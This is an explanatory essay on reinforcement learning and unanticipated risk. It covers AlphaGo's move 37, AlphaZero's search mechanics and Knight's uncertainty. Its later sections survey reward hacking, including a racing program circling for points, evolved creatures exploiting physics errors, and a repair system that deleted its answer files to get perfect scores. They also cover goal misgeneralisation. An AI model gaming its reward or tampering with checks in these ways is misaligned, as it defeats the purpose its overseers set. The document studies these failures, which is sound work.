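# Can learned systems respond to unanticipated risks, or only to problems with clear reward signals?

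## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a number that measures how well it did. Programs that learn this way have beaten the best human players of several games, some with moves that experts had not considered. The best known is move 37 in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. People disagree about what such moves show.

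Some think these programs give reason for hope, because if a program can find by itself what generations of strong players had missed, perhaps a similar program could find a good response to a danger that nobody had planned for. Others reply that every one of these programs had a perfect score to aim at. The rules of Go determine who wins, and nothing else matters for the purposes of the game, whereas a flood or a new kind of fraud comes with no such score. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) make the sceptical case more generally in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, arguing that machine learning largely overlooks the ability to cope with a future that differs in kind from the past.

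Much of this disagreement comes from treating several abilities as one. Distinguishing them requires terms from computer science and economics.

### Learning from a reward

A robot that vacuums a flat is always in some *state*: its position, its battery charge and what its sensors register about the floor nearby. It picks an *action*, such as driving forward, turning or going back to the charger. It is then in a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number. The designers might set the reward at 1 for each dirty patch the robot cleans and at 0 for everything else. The *reward signal* is the number the robot receives in this way during training. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values so that actions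 that led to more reward become more likely.

"More reward" needs a definition, because an action often pays off only later. The usual one is the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the next action, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one dirty patch is beside the robot, three more are in the hallway, and the battery allows only one of the two trips. Cleaning the near patch brings a reward of 1 at once and nothing afterwards, so its return is 1. The hallway trip brings rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. With γ at 0.9, its return is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 2.2, so training will favour the hallway. With γ at 0.5 and the same reward per patch, its return is only about 0.44, so training will favour the near patch.

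This arrangement can produce surprising behaviour because the designers specify what counts as success but not how to achieve it. Designers of a chess program normally reward it for winning, not for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to do that and lose the game. The program also has to explore, sometimes trying new actions to find out whether any of them are better. This exploration is the source of *novel strategies*, which are ways of reaching the rewarded goal that the designers neither programmed nor foresaw.

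*Self-play* is training in which a system's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponents improve as the system does, so it keeps facing players of about its own strength without needing a strong human opponent, and a simple trick stops working once the copies learn to counter it. An automatic check computes the reward from the rules of the game, typically +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward computed this way is called a *verifiable reward*. Self-play can therefore generate enormous numbers of games with hardly any human labour, but it cannot generate anything outside the rules, because every position comes from the same board and the same legal moves.

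A system's *training distribution* is the range of situations it meets while learning and how often it meets each one. If the robot's practice flats have a wet floor once in a million runs, wet floors are within the range but will barely affect the policy. In self-play, the distribution also shifts during training because stronger players reach different positions.

Most theory in the field assumes that a system will operate in the same world it trained in. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, describes an environment by a function p(s′, r | s, a). This is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and the reward r. For every state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. The system can learn to act well from experience without knowing them in advance. But the function covers everything that can happen in the model, so an event that the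 model leaves out has no probability at all.

### Risk, uncertainty and what nobody listed

Economists have argued for a century about whether people can safely think in this way. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) described three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation, which works for a fair die without a single throw. The second is counting similar cases. Nobody can calculate the chance that a house will burn, but an insurer can count how many burn in a large group and turn the danger into a fixed cost. The third is estimation, which is all a manufacturer can do when deciding whether to enlarge his factory, because the decision is so nearly unique that he has no set of similar cases to count. Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. He did not draw a hard border between them, since nothing in experience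 is completely without parallel, and he granted that the manufacturer will also have some degree of confidence in his own estimate.

Because of that concession, interpreters disagree about what Knight meant by uncertainty. On the common reading, he meant that people have no probabilities to work with. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued instead that Knight accepted that people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant cases in which insurance markets collapse. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, argued that the difficulty arises before anyone judges how probable an outcome is, because someone first has to think of the outcome. "The house burns down" and "the house does not burn down" make a complete list, and an owner and an insurer can agree on it. The manufacturer has to imagine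 what might happen before he can attach any numbers. This last reading fits learning programs best. In this sense, *Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty to which no probabilities can be attached, because the possibilities themselves are not all known.

Milton Friedman thought the distinction was invalid. John Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, quotes Friedman's textbook *Price Theory*: "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." Kay traces a serious argument for this view to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Someone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a person would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. He pays £1.20 for both and gets back £1 whatever the weather. On this view, a rational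 person must have consistent probabilities, even if he never writes them down.

Kay answers that sensible people decline most bets. When asked about something they cannot judge, they say they do not know, so nobody can exploit them. This seems right about betting, but it is less convincing when people cannot refuse. A driver who meets something strange on the road has to do something, even if she only brakes, and Friedman could say that her choice reveals the odds she was acting on.

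Friedman's objection is weaker against the missing list. It covers "every conceivable event", but the difficulty is with events that nobody has conceived of. One can add an entry called "something else" and give it a probability of, say, 5%. The probabilities then sum to one, but the entry doesn't indicate what to look out for or what to do. Learning programs illustrate the problem because they satisfy Friedman's description automatically. Lehman and colleagues note that a neural network will produce probabilities for its actions on any input, but that there is no theoretical reason to expect them to be sensible when the input is far from anything in training.

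The same paper lays out the possible combinations of known and unknown in a small table. Applied to the designers of the cleaning robot, they look like this:

| Combination | What it means | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Facts that the designers have and can state | The size of the practice flats |
| Known unknowns (risk) | Open questions whose possible answers they can list and weigh | Where the chairs will stand today |
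| Unknown knowns | Knowledge that is present but that nobody has spelled out | A learned habit of slowing down on loose rugs, which no one has noticed |
| Unknown unknowns (Knightian uncertainty) | Possibilities that are on nobody's list | No example is possible in advance, since naming one puts it on the list |

An *unanticipated risk* is a hazard of a kind that the designers neither included in training nor described in the reward. "Risk" has its everyday meaning here, not Knight's. The hazard can be one that other people would foresee. A firefighter could have told the designers that embers sometimes fall on rugs, but embers are still an unanticipated risk for this robot if they appear in neither the practice flats nor the reward.

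### Three abilities

Suppose the designers expected the robot to clean in parallel lanes and ignore the dust under the sofa, where it is too tall to fit. During training, it finds that running its fan in reverse blows this dust into the open, where the robot can collect it. This is a novel strategy for a given goal. Nobody programmed or foresaw it, and it lets the robot clean more patches per charge than any design the engineers had in mind.

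The same robot, which practised only in single-level flats, moves to a house with a staircase, drives over the edge and breaks. It lacked competence in a situation absent from training. The reward was not at fault, since a broken robot cleans no more patches and gets no more reward. If the practice flats had included stairs, falls would have lowered the return and the policy would have changed. But learning usually stops when training stops, and a robot that breaks in its first fall could not have learned from it anyway.

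A vase now stands between the robot and a dirty patch, in a flat that the robot knows well. The straight route knocks the vase over and reaches the patch on the third move, for a return of 0.81 (with γ at 0.9). The route around the vase takes two more moves and returns 0.66, so training will favour the straight route. This time the robot fails to behave well because the reward leaves out something that matters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same point with a robot carrying a box across a room. An objective that covers only the box implies indifference to the vase in the robot's path. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a household robot whose reward favours speed and which breaks valuable objects as a result. Leaving the vase out of the reward amounts to giving it a value of zero, so anything that the reward does count, even a second saved, will outweigh it.

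The robot would have learned about stairs with practice, but no amount of practice with this reward would teach it about the vase. More training would probably make matters worse, because the robot would get better at finding the shortest route. A wider training distribution, or some general caution in strange places, could address the problem with stairs. To avoid breaking the vase, the robot needs information about what people care about, which the reward does not contain.

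An ember on the rug combines both problems. The robot has never encountered one, and the reward doesn't penalise spreading a fire. If the sensors register the ember as a dirty patch, the reward even favours driving over it with the brush running. The robot's inventiveness under the sofa doesn't protect against this, and inventiveness can cause failures even without a new hazard. The search that found the reversed fan might also find that the robot can empty its dust bag onto the carpet and clean up the same dirt again, at one point per patch. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

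*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) draws similar distinctions with its own example of a cleaning robot. It separates negative side effects and reward gaming, which both come from a wrong objective, from bad decisions on inputs very different from those in training. Its list covers only things that can go wrong, so it has no category for useful invention.

A "clear" reward signal can be exact, meaning that a machine computes it without error, or complete, meaning that it counts everything that matters. In the vase example, the number of patches cleaned may be exact, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the vase. The result of a game of Go is both exact and complete, so success at Go cannot by itself show which property a program needs.

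### What would count as evidence

To show that a system found a novel strategy, an experimenter needs a record of what the designers built in and of any human examples the system learned from, because a strategy that looks original may have been copied. The strategy must also earn at least as much reward as the known ones. Surprising experts is not enough, because a mistake can surprise them too.

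To support a claim about situations absent from training, an experimenter has to know what the training contained. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the system is handling something new or repeating what it learned. The experimenter should also state how much further learning, if any, the system could do before the test, and compare its results with those in familiar conditions. How far the new situation is from the old ones matters a great deal, since a slightly darker floor is only a change of degree, while a staircase is something of a new kind. It helps if someone other than the builders chooses the test. No planned test can sample what nobody has imagined, because whoever sets it has thought of it, but it can sample what the builders did not imagine. Lehman and colleagues define robustness to the unforeseen as the capacity to succeed or at least to fail gracefully, so a robot that stops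 at the top of the stairs and waits for help would meet that standard even if it didn't finish the job.

To test how a system behaves when its reward leaves something out, the experimenter has to measure something that played no part in the reward, such as the number of broken objects. Behaving well must also mean earning less reward. If a cleaning robot leaves a vase intact only because the vase is nowhere near its route, or because the robot never leaves its charger, the result is not evidence of good conduct, so the test has to require both a clean floor and an intact vase. If the robot had also learned from human writing in which people are upset about broken vases, it might steer around vases even though breaking them did not affect its reward. That would be good conduct, but it would not be evidence that learning from the reward had produced it, because the information would have come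 from the people who wrote the texts.

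## Self-taught game programs and the moves nobody expected, 1959 to 2018

Board games were an early testing ground for learning from a reward. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published an account of a draughts program that improved partly by playing against a copy of itself. It scored positions with a formula and adjusted the formula when a score differed from the one it reached a little later. If the program scored a position as even but three moves later scored itself well ahead, the earlier score was probably too low, so the program raised it slightly. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used this method, called temporal-difference learning, in 1992 for the backgammon program TD-Gammon, with a neural network in place of Samuel's formula.

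It is hard to say how much these early programs discovered on their own. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the self-play programs for chess, draughts and backgammon all took hand-designed features of the position as input. Some also started with hand-chosen piece values or trained against existing programs. In Go, where two players compete for territory by placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, earlier programs that learned a value for each position from self-play had reached only a weak amateur level.

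### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

DeepMind, a Google-owned company in London, built AlphaGo with two neural networks. It first trained the *policy network* to predict the moves of human experts, then refined it by reinforcement learning. The *value network* learned to predict the winner from a position, using games the program played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with a *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies.

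AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee startled the commentators, and Lee spent 15 minutes thinking about his reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017). Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but decided it was creative when he saw this move.

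Google announced after the match that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, a number people often mistake for a measure of the program's genius. The number is easier to understand by looking at AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, which has a simpler design and a very similar search.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one network instead of two and started with random values in it. It never saw a human game. Its training repeats a loop:

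1. The network takes in a position and returns a probability *p* for each move, along with a number *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. Each *simulation* starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on the line. After 1,600 simulations, the search has visited some moves far more often than others. The shares of visits give a new set of probabilities, π.
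3. The program picks a move according to π and repeats the search for the next position, until the game ends. The rules then determine the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* comes closer to π and *v* comes closer to *z*. The program then plays more games with the improved network.

The loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. When the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better suggestions and can improve on them. As a safeguard, a new version of the network replaced the current best in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

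Training minimises a quantity called the *loss*:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, it is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term, a sum over all moves, is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search rated highly. If the search gave a move 0.7 and the network gave it 0.1, that move adds about 1.6 to the loss, but only 0.25 if the network also gave it 0.7. The last term keeps the network's adjustable values, together written as θ, from growing too large, and its coefficient k is tiny (0.0001).

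The program itself produces most of what the network learns from, including the positions, the suggested moves and the search that corrects those suggestions. Only the rules and the game's result, *z*, come from outside. Without *z*, the network and the search could converge on moves that lose.

### One move in ten thousand

During each simulation, the search has to decide which move to follow next. It picks the one with the highest score under this rule:

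score = Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

Q is the move's average value in the simulations so far, and P is its *prior*, the probability that the network gave it beforehand. N is the number of visits to all moves from this position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the score is a bonus that favours moves with a high prior but shrinks as the search visits them.

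Suppose there are only two moves, a familiar one with a prior of 0.9999 and a strange one with a prior of 0.0001. AlphaGo Zero gives an untried move a Q of 0, and we can suppose that the familiar move also averages 0, which means an even game. The search starts with the familiar move and keeps returning to it. After N visits, the bonuses are:

- familiar move: c × 0.9999 × √N/(1 + N)
- strange move: c × 0.0001 × √N

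Both scores contain c√N, so it cancels. The strange move scores higher once 0.0001 exceeds 0.9999/(1 + N), which happens when N passes 9,998. The search therefore first tries it after about 10,000 visits to the other move.

If the new position also looks even, the search goes back to the familiar move and doesn't try the strange one again until it has made about 20,000 visits. If the new position looks better, say +0.2, the strange move immediately has the higher score, and the search keeps returning to it as long as its average stays high enough. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits, so the strange move has to keep its lead for roughly another 10,000 visits before the program would play it.

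A small change in the familiar move's average value greatly changes how long the search takes to try the strange move. With c at 1, it would take only about 100 visits if the familiar move averaged −0.1, but about a million if it averaged +0.1. The search therefore tries alternatives much sooner when the familiar move is going badly.

In training games, 1,600 simulations would normally be too few to reach such an unlikely move. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. If the noise gives the strange move a share of 0.04, its prior rises to about 0.01 and the search tries it after about 100 visits. The network can then learn the value of moves that the search would otherwise have missed.

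This explains how AlphaGo could play a move that it rated as very unlikely. Its selection rule was almost identical, although a real position has many more than two candidate moves. The "one in ten thousand" was an estimate of how often a human would play move 37, and Bailey explains that the search took its priors from the network trained on human games. With such a low prior, the move must have had a very high value to be chosen. AlphaGo also estimated values by playing games out quickly to the end, but with a policy trained on human positions. Bailey concludes that the high value came from self-play, which is a sensible inference, though it rests on the published design rather than a record of the search. Silver and colleagues later confirmed that the version that played Lee had trained its value network on games AlphaGo played against itself.

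The low number is also evidence that AlphaGo did not copy the move, because a network trained on a great many expert games learned almost nothing from them that would suggest it. Together with the win, this makes move 37 a good example of a novel strategy, though one win can't prove that it was the best move. Luck also played some part. Bailey notes that another training run might never have explored moves of this kind, and then AlphaGo would not have learned their value.

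Lee also found such a move. Google gave his move 78 in the fourth game the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and it led to AlphaGo's only defeat. The number measures how surprising a move is, and people can find moves that surprising without millions of games of self-play. The selection rule may be one reason AlphaGo was vulnerable. The search also has to predict the opponent's replies, and it spends very little time on a reply with a tiny prior.

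### Playing without human examples

AlphaGo Zero made it easier to tell discovery from copying because it had no human games to copy. Its first training run produced 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against the older version's 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict human expert moves, and it did this very well, getting 60.4% right. AlphaGo Zero predicted these moves less accurately but was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours, so it had evidently found another way to play well.

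Much of what AlphaGo Zero found was already known, however. During training it came up with several of the *joseki* that professionals use, which are standard sequences for fighting over a corner. It later favoured variants that nobody had known. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in training.

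A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. DeepMind compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which used a similar method but started from human games | 4,858 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
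| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The last row of the table shows that without the search, AlphaGo Zero loses more than 2,000 points and drops below the oldest AlphaGo listed, even though its network had learned from the search throughout training. A large part of its strength came from looking ahead, which it could do only because it knew exactly what position each move would lead to.

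DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same method, whereas earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on methods designed for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, it was the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero was also much more selective about which positions it examined. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, searched 70 million.

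In chess, as in Go, AlphaZero arrived at many familiar ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network, although it had never seen a human game and its training did not reward playing like a person.

### What players learned from the programs

If the new strategies were sound, strong players should be able to learn from them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 for signs of this. It scores each move with KataGo, a later self-taught Go program. If KataGo's own choice gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97, which is 100 minus the difference of three percentage points.

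By this measure, professional play barely improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the strong programs that followed. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. This move had been coming later as more games were recorded, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

The researchers then compared the quality of these moves with that of all others, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than ordinary ones. Afterwards, ordinary moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and new moves 1.11 points higher, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points. New moves were therefore almost as good as ordinary ones, a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests. The paper also doesn't establish whether the novelty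 caused the improvement.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the computer's moves. The improvement remained after they removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is in a position that nobody has seen before. Players also did better immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from computer games to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's win so that moves copied from these games would no longer count as new.

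This is good evidence that players learned something more general than a list of moves. The main weakness is that move quality is measured by KataGo's evaluations. KataGo is much stronger than any professional in ordinary play, but researchers have since found ways to beat it, and a player who picked up its mistakes would also score well.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach new ideas deliberately. They first had to find some. When AlphaZero's network processes a chess position, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers. The researchers took the line of play that the search had chosen and compared it with lines that it had rejected. They looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

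v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ holds the network's internal numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the same for a rejected line. (This z has nothing to do with the game result.) A list of weights that passes this test describes something that the good line has more of. Many lists will pass, so the method picks the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero.

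To find which candidate concepts were worth teaching, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on other positions. They discarded 97.6% of the concepts because they could not find a version that played reasonable chess but seldom chose the same moves as the finished program. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

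Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

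Together, they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put his bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the detour isn't the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

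The study had only four players and no comparison group that solved two sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced already do so. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Still, some of the best players in the world seem to have learned to use ideas they had missed, so the ideas were not just quirks of the program.

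### How much the rules did

Sceptics objected from the start that these programs had exact rules, a perfect simulator and an unambiguous result, and that perhaps these advantages explained much of their success. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives this objection considerable support. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they supplied: the complete rules (including which moves are legal, what position each leads to and how to score a finished game), the grid layout of the board, and that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. They also say that their approach applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

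Under the scoring rules people use, the score of a Go game isn't well defined if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. Human players can agree on the score, but self-play training requires a definite result for every game. DeepMind therefore used a stricter set of rules, called Tromp–Taylor scoring, for self-play and Chinese rules for its test matches.

The simulator matters because the search uses it to work out what each move would lead to. In Go, the program can try 1,600 continuations before every move, and trying a terrible one does no harm. The cleaning robot has no such copy of the flat where it can test what would happen to a vase. It can only rely on a model that somebody built or that it learned, and either could be wrong about the very hazards the robot needs to avoid.

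DeepMind's later programs did without some of this help. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections, yet *Learning to Play* reports that it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which looked ahead without the rules. Its network turns the current board, or the picture on the screen, into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. For each move the search considers, another part of the network predicts the next hidden state, and the network uses that state to predict good moves and the likely outcome. The hidden states need not resemble a board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions. MuZero was still superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and it set new records on a collection of Atari video games, where earlier programs that planned ahead had done poorly.

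MuZero is a strong answer to the part of the objection about the simulator, because it shows that a program can learn how a game works well enough to plan ahead without using the rules. The answer is incomplete because MuZero still learned from games played in the real environment, where the actual rules decided what each move did. There was no limit on how much it could practise, and the rules did not change between practice and the test.

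MuZero still needed a result to learn from. Its training compared its predictions with the winner in board games and with the points awarded in Atari games. Without a winner or a score, its search would have had no basis for ranking one line of play above another. DeepMind had removed the human games, then the symmetries and then the use of the rules in planning, but each of these programs still received an exact score for what it did. Later systems that write mathematical proofs have a similar advantage, because a proof checker can determine whether they succeeded.

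## When the score or the training left something out, 2016 to 2026

DeepMind's board-game programs learned from the result of the game, which was all that mattered for their purposes. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game with a less reliable score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean good racing.

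The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Like move 37, the circling was a novel strategy. It was also specification gaming, because the score counted every target correctly but did not measure progress in the race.

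Google DeepMind (2020) uses the same case to explain a risk of *reward shaping*, which means giving a program small rewards on the way to a goal so that it doesn't have to reach the goal by luck before it can learn anything. These extra rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the course has 40 targets, and each lap of the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three targets. In three minutes the boat can make 18 laps and hit 54 targets, more than the whole course offers.

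Shaping is safe if the extra rewards are "potential-based". The designers give each state a number Φ, such as the fraction of the course the boat has completed, and reward only the changes in it:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ close to 1, a boat that gains 0.1 by going forward loses about 0.1 by coming back, so circling earns almost no extra reward. The same is true of loops the designers never imagined. But the method only keeps the extra rewards from distorting the main one, and the designers still have to make the main reward match what they want.

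### Creatures that fell over and programs that deleted the answers

Researchers in digital evolution had been telling each other similar stories for decades. In their experiments, a computer makes many copies of a program or design with random changes, scores them all and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of these stories from the people involved.

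In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land. He scored them by their average speed over ten seconds, expecting them to develop limbs or slither like snakes. Instead they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to go further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. Other creatures used errors in the simulated physics to move faster, and programs playing hide-and-seek later used such errors too.

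Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he tried to evolve jumping creatures. He first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height reached by the block that started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

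GenProg, a software repair system, evolves corrections to faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

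Lehman, Clune and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often this happens, but they think a faulty score is probably the most common source of surprise in their field. They also include many welcome surprises, and some results were both welcome and flawed. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as designs an earlier study had identified as probably the best possible, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

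### Why a better score can mean a worse result

Designers choose a score because it tracks what they want in the cases they have in mind. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including in cases they did not consider. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in language models. Early in training, answers with higher scores are better, but as the model produces less familiar kinds of answers, superficial signs of quality begin to determine most of the score. This can also happen when another model grades the answers against a written list of criteria.

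An example shows why the improvement can reverse. Suppose the cleaning robot divides ten units of effort between cleaning and handling things carefully. The owner's satisfaction is the square root of the effort spent on cleaning plus the square root of the effort spent on careful handling, but the reward counts only cleaning.

| Stage of training | Cleaning | Care | Unused | Owner's satisfaction |
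|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.41 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.45 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the robot cleans more by using effort that was going to waste. The owner benefits, and anyone checking at this stage would think the reward was working. Once no spare effort remains, the robot can improve its score only by taking effort away from care, and the owner ends up worse off than at the start.

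In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, only some of which appear in the system's objective. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, so it would not have settled.

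The theorem applies only where the attributes compete for resources, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state isn't necessarily bad overall. But precautions against unlisted hazards usually do take resources away from the rewarded task. A robot that keeps battery charge in reserve can clean less today. If neither the reward nor the practice runs include the emergencies that might require that charge, training will tend to eliminate the reserve.

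Listing every attribute doesn't solve the problem completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this framework to agents whose objectives include all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimisation can still end in catastrophe. It also gives a simple example in which the state with the highest score is the one people value least. An agent that optimises weakly moves among many states, but as optimisation gets stronger, its probability of ending up in the worst one approaches 1. The example was constructed to show what is possible, so it doesn't indicate how common such scores are.

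Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They show that when a system can choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random with fixed probabilities, only two kinds of score are unhackable. Either the score ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two is constant, in which case the score is useless as a guide.

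The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore behaves like an even slope on a map of possible policies. If the score rises towards the north and the true value towards the north-east, a step mostly west and slightly north raises the score and lowers the value. Such a step exists whenever the two slopes point in different directions. Whether training will take it is a separate question. Skalse and colleagues also find that useful unhackable scores always exist when the system can choose from only a finite set of policies.

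### The right reward and the wrong goal

A program can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. One experiment in the digital evolution collection was meant to produce neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. The networks did very well while ignoring almost everything about the food. The researchers always alternated food and poison, so the networks only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been right.

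Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a coincidence on purpose. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. The training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers placed it at random.

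The program still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Running past the coin earned nothing, unlike the boat's circling in CoastRunners, which earned a high score.

A program that always runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so results from this test need a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that a similar program collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline meant to measure accidental collection. The trained program may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

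To test whether the program was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues also made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the program reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. The part of the network that estimated future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin, giving its highest values just before the wall whether or not a coin was there.

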